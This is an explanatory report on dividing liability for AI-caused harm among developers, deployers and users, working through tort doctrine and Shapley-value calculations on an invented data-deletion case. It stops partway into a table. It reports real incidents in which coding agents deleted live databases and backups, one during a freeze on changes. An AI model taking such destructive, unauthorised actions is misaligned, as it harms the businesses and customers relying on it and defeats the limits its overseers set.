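# Dividing blame for AI-caused harm among developers, deployers, users and models

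## The parties, the harm and the kinds of responsibility

Apportionment is the division of one harm into shares, one for each responsible party. Courts have long done this for car crashes and industrial accidents. It is harder with AI systems because so many people influence what a system does. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and someone else tells the product what to do. Any of them may have been careless, and the model may have done something that none of them chose. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where a group is plainly responsible for an outcome but no single member seems to be.

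Lawyers mostly divide responsibility for AI-caused harm by percentages of fault. Economists and computer scientists have proposed formulas. The best known is the Shapley value, which assigns each party the average amount of harm its conduct added. Before using either method, someone has to decide who the parties are, what harm to divide, and what "responsible" means.

### Who the parties are

The developer trains a model and releases or sells it. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and operates it. The user gives the deployed system its instructions. The victim is whoever suffers the loss, and may never have heard of the other three. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain in nearly the same words and adds that one chain can contain several deployers, in sequence or in parallel.

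Sources differ in what they call these parties and in how many they list. Reed and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer of an AI system and "deployer" for the party this report calls the user, so a "deployer" in European legislation may not be a deployer in this report's sense. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under a senior judge, published a non-binding statement of how English private law applies to AI harms. Its list of participants, which Whittaker summarises in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, also includes data providers and hosting suppliers.

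Real incidents don't always fit these roles neatly. In April 2026 a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software commands on its own) deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor the deployer and PocketOS the user, but PocketOS was also a victim, along with its customers, who lost reservations and records.

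Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, was also involved. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Jer Crane of PocketOS emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model. A single command to Railway could wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume, and credentials with broad permissions let the agent move from a test environment into the live one. Railway could be considered a second deployer, a host with a separate role, or part of the background, and the choice changes how many shares of blame there are.

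One party can also hold several roles. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems, and Replit supplied both the agent and the development platform. Replit therefore did the jobs that Cursor and Railway split between them. A developer that uses its own model for internal work is developer, deployer and user at once.

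These roles matter for apportionment because they come with different knowledge. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but do not know how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults that a developer or deployer has already found. This generalisation will sometimes fail. For example, a large bank building on a small firm's model may well be the more expert of the two. Still, it is a reason to distrust any rule that assigns the whole cost to one role in advance.

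The model differs from the other parties because no legal system treats it as a person, even though its behaviour is usually the event that needs explaining. Whether anyone can sensibly blame it is a separate dispute.

### Four things that "blame" can mean

Someone who says a company is to blame for a lost database might mean that its conduct caused the loss, that it deserves moral criticism, that it broke a legal duty, or that it has to pay. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a percentage labeled "blame" doesn't show which one it measures.

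*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful template for claims about responsibility, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", in which the speaker must specify each part. The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence can be an output of the AI system, a human or institutional decision, action or omission, or a consequence such as a collision. "Is responsible for" can have four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties attached to a position), legal liability and moral responsibility.

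Whether a party is responsible depends on which occurrence is meant. A developer can be responsible for deciding to release a faulty model without being responsible for the instruction that started it on a particular occasion. Two people may disagree about the developer's share only because they have different occurrences in mind.

Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if its conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the outcome. A missing backup passes this test if the deletion and the missing backup together were sufficient for permanent loss, but the deletion alone was not. The test separates causes from non-causes but does not rank the causes. Porter and colleagues mention that philosophers have proposed measures of causal weight, but they adopt none, so their framework can determine who gets a share of responsibility but not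 how large each share is.

Moral responsibility has stricter conditions. The actor must have been a cause of the harm, must have been able in practice to choose otherwise, and must have been able to reasonably foresee the consequences. If the actor meets these conditions, it is fair to ask it for its reasons. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care or respect for others. An AI system can satisfy only the causal condition. On this account, it can have tasks but no duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

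The York scheme puts legal fault and the obligation to pay under one heading, liability. It is better to separate them when dividing money, because people often pay without having done anything wrong. If an employee crashes a company car on company business, the employer may owe the damages even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. A careless party may also pay nothing because it has no money or because nobody sues it.

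The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how different kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. An Uber test vehicle killed her while a safety driver sat inside to supervise. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party to bear criminal liability. Prosecutors said that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil claim out of court, as Porter and colleagues recount in an earlier version of their paper. Any compensation therefore came from a company that no court had found at fault. The automated driving system was among the causes of the death but could be neither punished nor made to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they also point to well-documented engineering failures and suggest that the person nearest to an accident is often not the most morally culpable. They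 use existing terms for such a person, who is a "liability sink" when absorbing the legal liability and a "moral crumple zone" when absorbing the moral blame.

A guilty plea and a settlement are poor evidence of how blame should have been divided, because no court compared the parties' conduct. The case does establish that the question "who was responsible?" can have more than one correct answer for a single death.

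### The deleted-data example

Real incidents have disputed facts and missing figures, so the calculations will use an invented incident. A customer who did nothing wrong loses $100,000 when a coding agent deletes their data. The developer knew that the agent sometimes deleted files and did not fix it. The deployer gave the agent access to live data without backups. The user told the agent to "clean up" and checked nothing.

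The case resembles PocketOS but is simpler, because the user and the victim are different parties, there is no separate cloud host, and nobody meant any harm. Each of the three contributors also has a distinct failing. The developer knew most about the defect, the deployer controlled what the agent could reach, and the user chose the words and was best placed to check what the agent was doing. People who think knowledge matters most will lean towards blaming the developer, while those who give more weight to control will probably blame the deployer.

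The story describes what each party did, but not what would have happened if one of them had behaved better, which every method of calculation needs. A repaired agent might still have misread "clean up". A backup might have saved everything, or only last week's copy. Two people who agree on every fact above can reach different shares if they make different assumptions about these outcomes.

### The tort law that the example needs

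A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm the law recognises, and for which the victim can sue. Negligence is the most common tort claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what an American plaintiff ordinarily has to prove in a negligence case: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered a recognised injury, and the breach caused that injury.

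The duty is usually one of reasonable care, and a breach is conduct that falls below it. In the example, the customer would argue that a careful developer fixes a known deletion fault or at least warns about it, that a careful deployer keeps backups, and that a careful user reads what the agent proposes to remove. Each claim can be disputed. The developer, for example, might answer that the fault was rare and that it had warned its deployers to limit the agent's access. The invented facts include no such warning, which is one reason the developer looks bad.

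Legal causation has two parts, but on the conventional view only cause in fact is really about causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Courts normally test for it by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the case law that Open Casebook quotes, likewise defines conduct as a factual cause when the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". If a backup would have restored all of a customer's data, the deployer's failure to keep one is a but-for cause of the entire $100,000 loss. The developer's failure and the user's may also be but-for causes of the entire loss, because the test does not divide a loss among its causes.

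The test is also known to work poorly when several breaches combine to cause harm and no single breach was necessary. In such cases, English courts can sometimes accept proof that a party "materially contributed" to a single harm, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains in its account of the UK statement.

The other part of causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, is closer to a policy judgement. It limits liability to harms connected directly enough to the breach, usually those the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Foreseeability matters a great deal in AI cases because the systems are hard to predict. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless "acts of the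 kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on how broadly a court defines "kind". The developer in the example could foresee that its agent would delete files, but its lawyers would try to make the court ask the narrower question of whether it could foresee the loss of a whole live data set with no copy.

Lawyers call a harm indivisible when no one can trace separate parts of it to separate defendants. If the developer's fault had caused the agent to delete the customer's invoices, and someone else had carelessly destroyed the customer's photographs a week later, each party could pay for what it destroyed. The $100,000 loss is indivisible because everyone's conduct combined to destroy the same data, and no part of the loss can be traced to the developer alone. The case therefore needs a rule for apportioning it.

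A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller is liable for injury caused by a defect in its product even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the customer would have to show that the agent was defective but not that the developer was careless. It is doubtful whether this rule covers a coding agent. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In England, strict liability probably does not cover pure software, according to Whittaker's summary. I therefore expect a claim over the deleted data to rest mainly on fault, at least for now.

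A further obstacle is that American courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial harm, such as lost revenue, where no one suffered bodily injury or property damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a stock trader's parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's word cannot sue the trader, however foreseeable the loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the developer's duty where an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, such as fraud, but it is not obvious that a clumsy deletion qualifies. The customer would do better to argue that the data was property and that the agent damaged it. There is little case law. When the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project began in 2024, its reporter Mark Geistfeld said there were not yet enough decisions to restate,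 and the project is limited to physical harms.

The example assumes that the customer overcomes this obstacle and can recover the full $100,000. It also ignores contracts, although in practice they will often decide how companies in a supply chain share a loss among themselves. Because the customer was blameless, the damages are not reduced for the victim's own fault, but a court might well consider such a reduction if a firm in PocketOS's position sued. Without such a claim, the customer would bear the loss. Under English law, as Slaughter and May put it in their note on the UK statement, the risk of harm that arises without fault typically "lies where it falls".

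## Calculating shares with the Shapley value

To divide the customer's $100,000 by contribution, a court would have to ask how much the customer would have lost if only some of the three parties had been careless. Game theorists call the list of answers, one for every possible group of parties, a characteristic function. The economists Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, explain what the entries mean when the parties are wrongdoers. The entry for the whole group is the loss that actually occurred. Every other entry is the loss that would have occurred if everyone outside the group had behaved properly.

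Suppose the entries for the deleted data are these, in thousands of dollars:

| Careless parties | Loss | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 10 | The faulty agent deletes files, and the backup lacks the newest work |
| Deployer only | 0 | There is no backup, but a sound agent with clear instructions deletes nothing important |
| User only | 0 | A sound agent takes "clean up" too far, but the backup restores everything |
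| Developer and deployer | 60 | The faulty agent deletes files that have no backup, until the user notices and stops it |
| Developer and user | 20 | Nobody stops the faulty agent, and the backup lacks the newest work |
| Deployer and user | 30 | A sound agent takes "clean up" too far, and there is no backup |
| All three | 100 | The actual incident |

These figures are invented, and in a lawsuit someone would have to prove the real ones. American courts have long accepted estimates of this kind. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) mentions a 1932 New Hampshire case, *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, in which a boy falling from a bridge grabbed exposed electric wires and died. The fall would have badly injured or killed him anyway, so the court held the electric company responsible only for the additional harm. In *Hillrichs v. Avco*, a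 man lost his fingers in a corn harvester that had no emergency stop, and an Iowa court thought a jury could estimate how much of the injury one would have prevented. A coding tool that deletes data without asking for confirmation would raise much the same question.

Courts don't let juries simply guess, though. In *Harris v. ShopKo*, the Utah Supreme Court (2013) held that defendants are liable only for the injuries their negligence caused, which can exclude harm due to a pre-existing condition. But it also found that ShopKo had not given the jury enough evidence to separate the two on a nonarbitrary basis. The Shapley calculation is consistent with the court's rule because the characteristic function is, by convention, zero when nobody was careless. The court therefore has to subtract any loss that would have happened anyway before dividing the rest.

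### Averaging over every order

The harm added by the deployer's carelessness depends on who else was careless. If the developer and user had both been careful, it would have added nothing. If only the user had also been careless, it would have added 30. If only the developer had also been careless, it would have added 50, by raising the loss from 10 to 60. With both of them careless, it added 80, by raising the loss from 20 to 100. These four differences are the deployer's marginal contributions, and nothing in the facts makes one of them the right measure of the harm it added.

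The but-for test uses only the last of them. By that measure, the developer accounts for 70, the deployer for 80 and the user for 40. These add up to 190, nearly twice the actual loss, so they can't serve as shares.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an average in 1953. Imagine that the parties become careless one at a time, and charge each of them with the harm that appears when it does. Three parties can come in six orders:

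| Order | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Developer, user, deployer | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Deployer, developer, user | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Deployer, user, developer | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| User, developer, deployer | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| User, deployer, developer | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The developer and the deployer each owe $40,000 and the user owes $20,000. The method counts all six orders equally, regardless of who acted first. The developer trained its model long before the user typed anything, but this does not affect their shares.

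Listing orders becomes tedious as the number of parties grows (five parties have 120), and the usual formula groups the orders that give the same result:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S) - v(S \setminus i)\big]$$

$\phi_i$ is the share of party $i$, $n$ is the number of parties, $S$ runs over every group that includes party $i$, $s$ is the number of parties in that group, and $v$ is the characteristic function. The bracket is party $i$'s marginal contribution to the group, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which party $i$ completes exactly that group. With three parties, the fraction is 1/3 when party $i$ comes first or last, and 1/6 when it comes second after a particular other party. The developer's share is therefore 10/3 + 60/6 + 20/6 + 70/3 = 40.

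The deployer owes as much as the developer even though the deployer's carelessness, unlike the developer's, would have been harmless by itself. This is because a missing backup makes other people's mistakes much more harmful, and the average includes situations where those mistakes have already happened.

### The same shares, component by component

A second way to calculate the shares doesn't use orderings of the parties. It starts with the harm each party would have caused alone, which is 10 for the developer and nothing for the others. It then adds the extra harm that each pair causes together, beyond what its members cause separately. For the developer and deployer this is 60 minus 10, or 50. For the developer and user it is 20 minus 10, or 10. For the deployer and user it is the full 30. These four amounts add up to the total harm of 100, so there is no extra harm that arises only when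 all three parties are involved.

The Shapley value splits each pair's amount equally between its two members. The developer therefore pays 10 + 25 + 5 = 40, the deployer 25 + 15 = 40, and the user 5 + 15 = 20.

The results agree because dividing each component equally among the parties that produce it always gives the Shapley value. John Harsanyi, who introduced these components in 1959 under the name "dividends", proved this, as *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) recounts. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) applies the same technique to shocks that spread through a network. Its rule is a Shapley value that splits the responsibility for each path equally among the agents that pass the shock on.

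I expect the component version to be more useful to a court, because it shows what the parties are really arguing about. Half of the customer's loss arose from the combination of a faulty agent and a missing backup, and the user had nothing to do with that half.

### Which judgments are acceptable

The Shapley value gives one of many possible divisions, and a judge might want to know which others are defensible. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. Their later article in the *Journal of Legal Studies* restates this as two conditions: every group must pay at least the harm it would have caused without the others, and no group may pay more than the harm its conduct added. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet these conditions the core.

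The division 40/40/20 passes for every group:

| Group | Harm it causes alone | What it pays | Harm its conduct adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Deployer | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| User | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Developer and deployer | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Developer and user | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Deployer and user | 30 | 60 | 90 |

If the shares add up to the whole loss, the two conditions are equivalent. For a loss of 100, requiring the developer and deployer together to pay at least 60 is the same as requiring the user to pay no more than 40. If the pair paid less than 60, the user, not the pair, would object, because the user would have to make up the difference.

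A judgment that charged the user half the loss would fail the test, because 50 is more than the 40 that the user's conduct added. But the test excludes little. Three very different judgments all pass: one that charges each party an equal 33.3, one that charges the developer 65, the user 35 and the deployer nothing, and one that charges the deployer 80 and the other two 10 each. The core rules out certain kinds of unfairness, but a court that relied on it alone would still have to choose among widely different divisions of the loss.

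### Harms that follow one another

Ferey and Dehez's work on tort law mostly concerns successive injuries, where one party causes a harm and others then make it worse. They chose these cases partly because the hypothetical losses are easier to know. If each later wrong could do damage only because of the earlier ones, a court needs to know only how much damage each wrong added, rather than the loss that every possible group of parties would have caused.

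Suppose that in a different incident with the same three parties, the developer's faulty agent deletes $30,000 worth of files. The deployer botches the recovery and destroys another $40,000 worth, and the user then overwrites the remaining copies, worth $30,000. Without the deletion there would have been no recovery to botch, so the developer helped to cause all three losses. The deployer helped to cause the last two, and the user only the last. The Shapley value assigns the first loss to the developer, splits the second equally between the developer and deployer, and splits the third equally among all three. The developer therefore pays $60,000 (30,000 + 20,000 + 10,000), the deployer $30,000 (20,000 + 10,000), and the user $10,000.

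Ferey and Dehez find the same reasoning in an English judgment from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank where she worked. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought to recover part of it from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the trust for the other 75%. The bank bore about £81,947 and the trust about £84,006. If the court had divided the second harm equally, the bank would have paid £109,949 in total.

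The American version of this procedure is in the Restatement's volume on apportionment, published in 2000. The American Law Institute drafted the volume in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative liability, under which juries divide damages by comparing the parties' responsibility. Under Section 26, the factfinder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) first divides the damages by causation into the smallest parts it can, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part that add up to 100.

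In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a driver carelessly hits a guardrail in a car with a defective door latch. The door opens, and the passenger is thrown out and suffers serious neurological injuries. The jury estimates what the injuries would have been with the door shut, and the driver alone pays for those. The jury then divides the additional injury between the driver and the manufacturer by percentages. Ferey and Dehez argue that the first step amounts to filling in a characteristic function, and the second to using a version of the Shapley value with unequal weights.

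The original deleted-data example doesn't form a chain of this kind, because the deployer and user could have lost $30,000 of data even with a sound agent. The two steps still make sense for it if a court accepts the figures in the table. The loss is indivisible without those figures, but a court that accepted them could say that the user's conduct added only 40 of the 100, which would give it a basis for dividing the damages by causation.

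If the court knew only that the harm needed all three failings, every entry except the last would be zero. The Shapley value would then give each party a third, and every possible division would count as acceptable. A court that wanted unequal shares could base them only on its percentages of fault. The Shapley value's practical usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the parties can prove the hypothetical losses.

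### Weights for misconduct

The calculation so far leaves out how badly each party behaved. A developer that ignored a hundred reports of deleted files would owe the same amount as one that overlooked a single ambiguous report, if the hypothetical losses were the same. Ferey and Dehez account for misconduct with the weighted Shapley value. They give each party a weight and divide each component in proportion to the weights of the parties that produced it.

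Suppose a judge thinks the deployer twice as culpable as each of the others. The weights are then 1 for the developer, 2 for the deployer and 1 for the user:

| Component | Amount | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Developer and deployer | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 | – |
| Developer and user | 10 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Deployer and user | 30 | – | 20 | 10 |
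| Total | 100 | 31.7 | 53.3 | 15 |

The deployer's share rises from 40 to 53.3. It does not double, and it isn't exactly twice the developer's, because the weights affect only the components in which the deployer had a part. The same limit applies to every party. The user's share cannot exceed 40, however culpable it was, and the developer still bears the 10 it would have caused alone, even if it seems innocent by comparison.

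This is an advantage over the simpler practice of assigning percentages to the whole loss at once. If a jury assigned half of the total fault to the user and a quarter each to the developer and deployer, the one-step method would charge the user $50,000. If the same proportions are used as weights, the user owes about $26,700. The Restatement's commentary criticises the one-step method because it can make a party liable for more damage than that party caused, as it would here.

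Weights are less flexible than the Restatement's procedure, however. Suppose the judge considers the developer and deployer equally to blame for the 50 they caused together, and the deployer and user equally to blame for their 30. If each party has a single weight, all three weights must be equal, so the developer and user must also split their 10 equally. But the judge might think that the developer, which knew about the defect, deserves nearly all the blame for that part. The Restatement allows this because it calls for separate percentages for each component. Dehez acknowledges the difference and suggests that separate divisions may describe judgments better than weights do. The weighted Shapley value therefore matches the two-step process exactly for two parties, as in *Webb*, but only approximately for three or more.

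A more serious problem arises when the parties' contributions overlap. Suppose the developer's fault would have cost the customer $90,000 if either the deployer or the user had been careless, $100,000 if both had been, and nothing otherwise. Each of the two pairs that include the developer then has a component of $90,000. These add up to $180,000, so the component for all three parties must be -$80,000 to bring the total to $100,000. If the developer has a weight of 1 and the others have 10 each, the deployer pays $43,700. If the judge then decides that the deployer was twice as culpable and raises its weight to 20, its share falls to $34,100. This happens because the negative component reduces what each party pays, and a party with a greater weight gets more of that reduction.

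Dehez calls this possibility "an embarrassing fact" and credits Guillermo Owen with noticing it in 1968. Haeringer proposed a variant in 2006 that avoids it by giving a party with a larger weight less of any negative component. But both of the deployer's shares also fail the test of the core, since its carelessness added only 10 to the harm the other two would have caused. Even the unweighted Shapley value fails this test, because it assigns the deployer 18.3.

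None of this can happen if every component is zero or positive, as in the main example and in all successive injuries. Any division of the components then gives an acceptable judgment, and every acceptable judgment corresponds to some choice of weights. Game theorists have also found looser conditions. Skoda and Venel (2023), in *Weighted average-convexity and Shapley values*, prove one under which the shares for a particular set of weights are in the core. But software incidents often involve several mistakes that would each have let the same fault through, so a court should check for such overlap before relying on the result.

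### Do the axioms fit tort law?

Mathematicians usually justify the Shapley value by its axioms, a set of conditions that only it satisfies in full. Dehez and Ferey claim that these axioms are in line with fundamental principles of tort law. If so, a court that accepted those principles would already be committed to the Shapley value.

Some of the axioms do fit tort law. The shares must add up to the whole loss, and compensatory damages likewise aim to cover the victim's full loss and no more (punitive damages are an exception, which Ferey and Dehez set aside). A party whose conduct adds nothing to the loss caused by any group pays nothing, as tort law's causation requirement suggests. For successive injuries, what a party owes does not depend on harm that happened before it acted. Similarly, a doctor who bungles the treatment of an injured patient is legally liable for making the injury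 worse, but not for the original accident.

Another axiom, additivity, requires that dividing two harms separately gives the same totals as dividing them together. In their article on overdetermined causation, Ferey and Dehez imagine three polluters, A, B and C, and two fish farms. A and B ruin one farm, and B and C ruin the other. B should owe the same amount whether one court hears both claims or two courts hear one each. This is sensible and resembles the Restatement's practice of dividing each component and adding up the results. Additivity gives no special support to the Shapley value, though, because equal division also satisfies it.

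The claim fails on symmetry, which requires two parties who add the same harm to every group to pay the same amount. Comparative fault is designed to treat such parties differently if one of them behaved worse. Ferey and Dehez accept this and introduce weights for that reason, quoting the economist Peyton Young's observation that symmetry is not plausible when the parties differ in some other way that ought to matter. The weighted version is the one that resembles tort law, but it gives up symmetry, which is among the axioms that single out the Shapley value. The remaining axioms allow a different rule for each set of weights, so a judge who accepts them still has to choose the weights before calculating the shares.

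The resemblance to actual judgments is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Webb*, any split of the amputation damages between 0/100 and 100/0 would have matched some pair of weights, so the case could hardly have contradicted the theory. The core even includes a judgment that the Restatement's commentary criticises. In *Alpha Navigation*, a ship's crew negligently started a fire at a dock, and the dock's owner negligently sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court made the dock's owner pay for all the later damage. The commentary objects that the crew's negligence also caused this damage, but nobody paid more than they had added to the damage, so the judgment is acceptable in Ferey and Dehez's sense.

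A better test would be to count how many judgments in a large set fall outside the core. Dehez and Ferey planned something like this with a database of French appeal-court decisions, according to a project page from the ANR, the French research agency that funded their work.

The theory also leaves open who should choose the weights, and how. Under the Restatement the factfinder assigns the percentages, and in *Webb* the judges of the Court of Appeal set them. The judges briefly explained the 25% and 75% shares by saying that the bank had put a vulnerable woman in the doctors' hands, but that the doctors' negligence was "much more responsible" for the amputation. They did not explain why the trust's share was 75% and not 65% or 85%. In the deleted-data example, raising the deployer's weight from 2 to 3 would increase its share from 53.3 to 60, a difference of $6,700, and no formula can show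 which weight is right.

The judges in *Webb* may not have been rating misconduct alone, either. "More responsible for the amputation" could mean that the doctors behaved worse, or that their advice did more to cause the amputation. The difference matters because the characteristic function already measures how much harm each party's conduct added. A jury that thinks the deployer especially culpable *because* the missing backup was so costly would count the same fact twice, once in the table and again in the weight. A judge could tell jurors to rate each party's carelessness as though they didn't know how much harm had followed, but they may find that difficult after hearing evidence about a $100,000 loss.

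## Choosing what each party is compared with

The 40/40/20 division of the customer's $100,000 depends on what each party would have done if it had been careful. In the original table, a careful developer repairs the agent, a careful deployer keeps a backup, and a careful user gives a clear instruction. Each of these is a counterfactual baseline, the imagined conduct that a court compares with what the party actually did.

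Suppose the court compares the user with someone who did not use the agent at all, instead of someone who gave it a careful instruction. An agent that nobody runs deletes nothing, so every group without the user now causes no harm. The entry for the developer alone falls from 10 to zero, and the entry for the developer and deployer falls from 60 to zero. The other entries stay the same. Splitting each component equally among the parties that produce it now gives:

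| Component | Amount | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and user | 20 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Deployer and user | 30 | – | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Total | 100 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 41.7 |

Changing the baseline moves the user from owing the least to owing the most, although the user's conduct is the same. The difference comes mainly from the half of the loss that arose from the faulty agent and the missing backup. Under the first baseline, that half did not depend on the user, but under the second it also depended on the user, because someone had to start the agent.

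The developer's and deployer's baselines matter just as much. Each row below changes only what it mentions and leaves the rest of the example alone:

| Change to the baseline | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: everyone would have taken due care | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The user would not have used the agent | 26.7 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| The developer would not have released the agent, and nothing would have replaced it | 50 | 35 | 15 |
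| None of the three would have taken part | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The developer would have warned the deployer instead of repairing the agent | 6.7 | 71.7 | 21.7 |
| The deployer would have backed up every change immediately | 33.3 | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| The deployer would have followed an industry that keeps no backups | 65 | 0 | 35 |

### Taking care or staying out

Due care is the usual baseline in negligence law. Shavell (2024) explains in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability Under the Negligence Rule* that a speeding driver is liable only if the accident would not have happened at a reasonable speed. Shavell proposes asking instead whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving.

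Shavell's formal model distinguishes three kinds of situation. In a safe situation, no harm occurs whatever the driver does. In a risky one, harm occurs only if the driver is careless. In a dangerous one, even a careful driver causes harm, and only staying at home would prevent it. Under the present rule, a careless driver pays for accidents in risky situations. Under Shavell's rule, the careless driver would also pay for those in dangerous situations. The argument for this is that it can be difficult or impossible to prove that care would have prevented a particular accident, and careless people who escape liability have less reason to be careful. Someone who drove carefully would still pay nothing. The user in the example could therefore face the stricter comparison without anyone claiming that it was wrong to use a coding agent.

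The proposal works less well for dividing a loss among several careless parties. If a court compares what each of the three parties did with not taking part, harm occurs only when all three take part, so each owes a third. It no longer matters that a backup would have saved most of the data, or that the agent was faulty. This is a reason not to use the same comparison for apportionment, but it is not an objection to Shavell's article, which is about whether one negligent party should be liable.

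For the developer, "not taking part" means not releasing the agent, so the developer's share also depends on what would have replaced it. If nothing would have, the developer owes 50. If the deployer would have bought a sound agent from a competitor, the developer's share returns to 40. If the competitor's agent would have had the same fault, the release added nothing and the developer owes nothing. Under this baseline, a developer can therefore escape blame because someone else would have sold the same faulty product, an excuse most people would reject. The due-care baseline avoids this problem because it compares the developer's agent only with a repaired version of the same agent.

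The user has a similar replacement problem, because someone who does not use an agent may clean up the files by hand, and people delete the wrong folder too. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares a system in which an AI and a human reviewer share decisions with one in which humans make all of them. It treats the decision to bring in the AI as blameworthy only to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than it was with humans alone, and reduces the blame further if the AI made the work cheaper. With that baseline, the user would not be answerable for files that a person working by hand would have lost anyway.

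### Different kinds of care

Even if everyone accepts due care as the baseline, there may be several ways to be careful. The developer could have repaired the fault or told deployers to keep the agent away from live data.

Suppose a careful deployer would have followed such a warning and lost nothing, but a careless deployer would have ignored it. The warning would then have saved nothing in any group that includes the careless deployer, since the faulty agent would still have destroyed $60,000 of data if the user was careful and $100,000 if the user was careless. The developer's silence matters only when the deployer would have listened, so the developer's share drops from 40 to 6.7 and the deployer's rises to 71.7.

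The developer's lawyers would therefore argue that the law required only a warning, and everyone else would argue that the developer should have repaired the agent. Chatbot lawsuits already involve similar arguments. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes plaintiffs who allege that companies weakened or removed safety features, and who point to safer designs such as hard refusals for self-harm content. Unlike a warning, a hard refusal works even when others are careless. In general, a party that omits such a precaution will bear a larger share of the blame.

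### The best available action

Computer scientists who study groups of automated agents often use a stricter baseline than due care. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure a group's part in a failure by how much better the result would have been if its members had acted optimally while everyone else behaved as they did. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses imagined worlds in which some agents follow the policy that makes a safety violation least likely. The stricter baseline is convenient in a simulation, where a program can calculate the best action but not what a reasonable person would do.

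For the deployer, the best available action might be to back up every change as soon as it happens. Compared with that, the deployer's share would be 48.3 instead of 40. It kept no backup in either case, but a continuous backup would have saved the $10,000 or $20,000 worth of data that an ordinary one would have missed. The higher share seems harsh if continuous backups are expensive and few customers want to pay for them.

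If avoiding harm is the only aim, the best option for a user with a faulty agent and no backup is to leave the agent switched off, which brings back the 41.7. Triantafyllou and colleagues can avoid this result because they score performance by total reward, which may include the value of getting the work done. A court would have to do something similar, and weighing the benefits of using the agent against the risks is close to a test of due care.

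### Two cars at an icy junction

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the best-action baseline to an outcome that depends partly on luck. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. The first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. They crash if neither stops. In the case to be explained, neither car brakes.

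The characteristic function here gives the chance of a crash, not an amount of money. Cars in the group drive as they actually did, and any car outside it does whatever makes a crash least likely, which means braking:

| Cars that drive as they did | What the others do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
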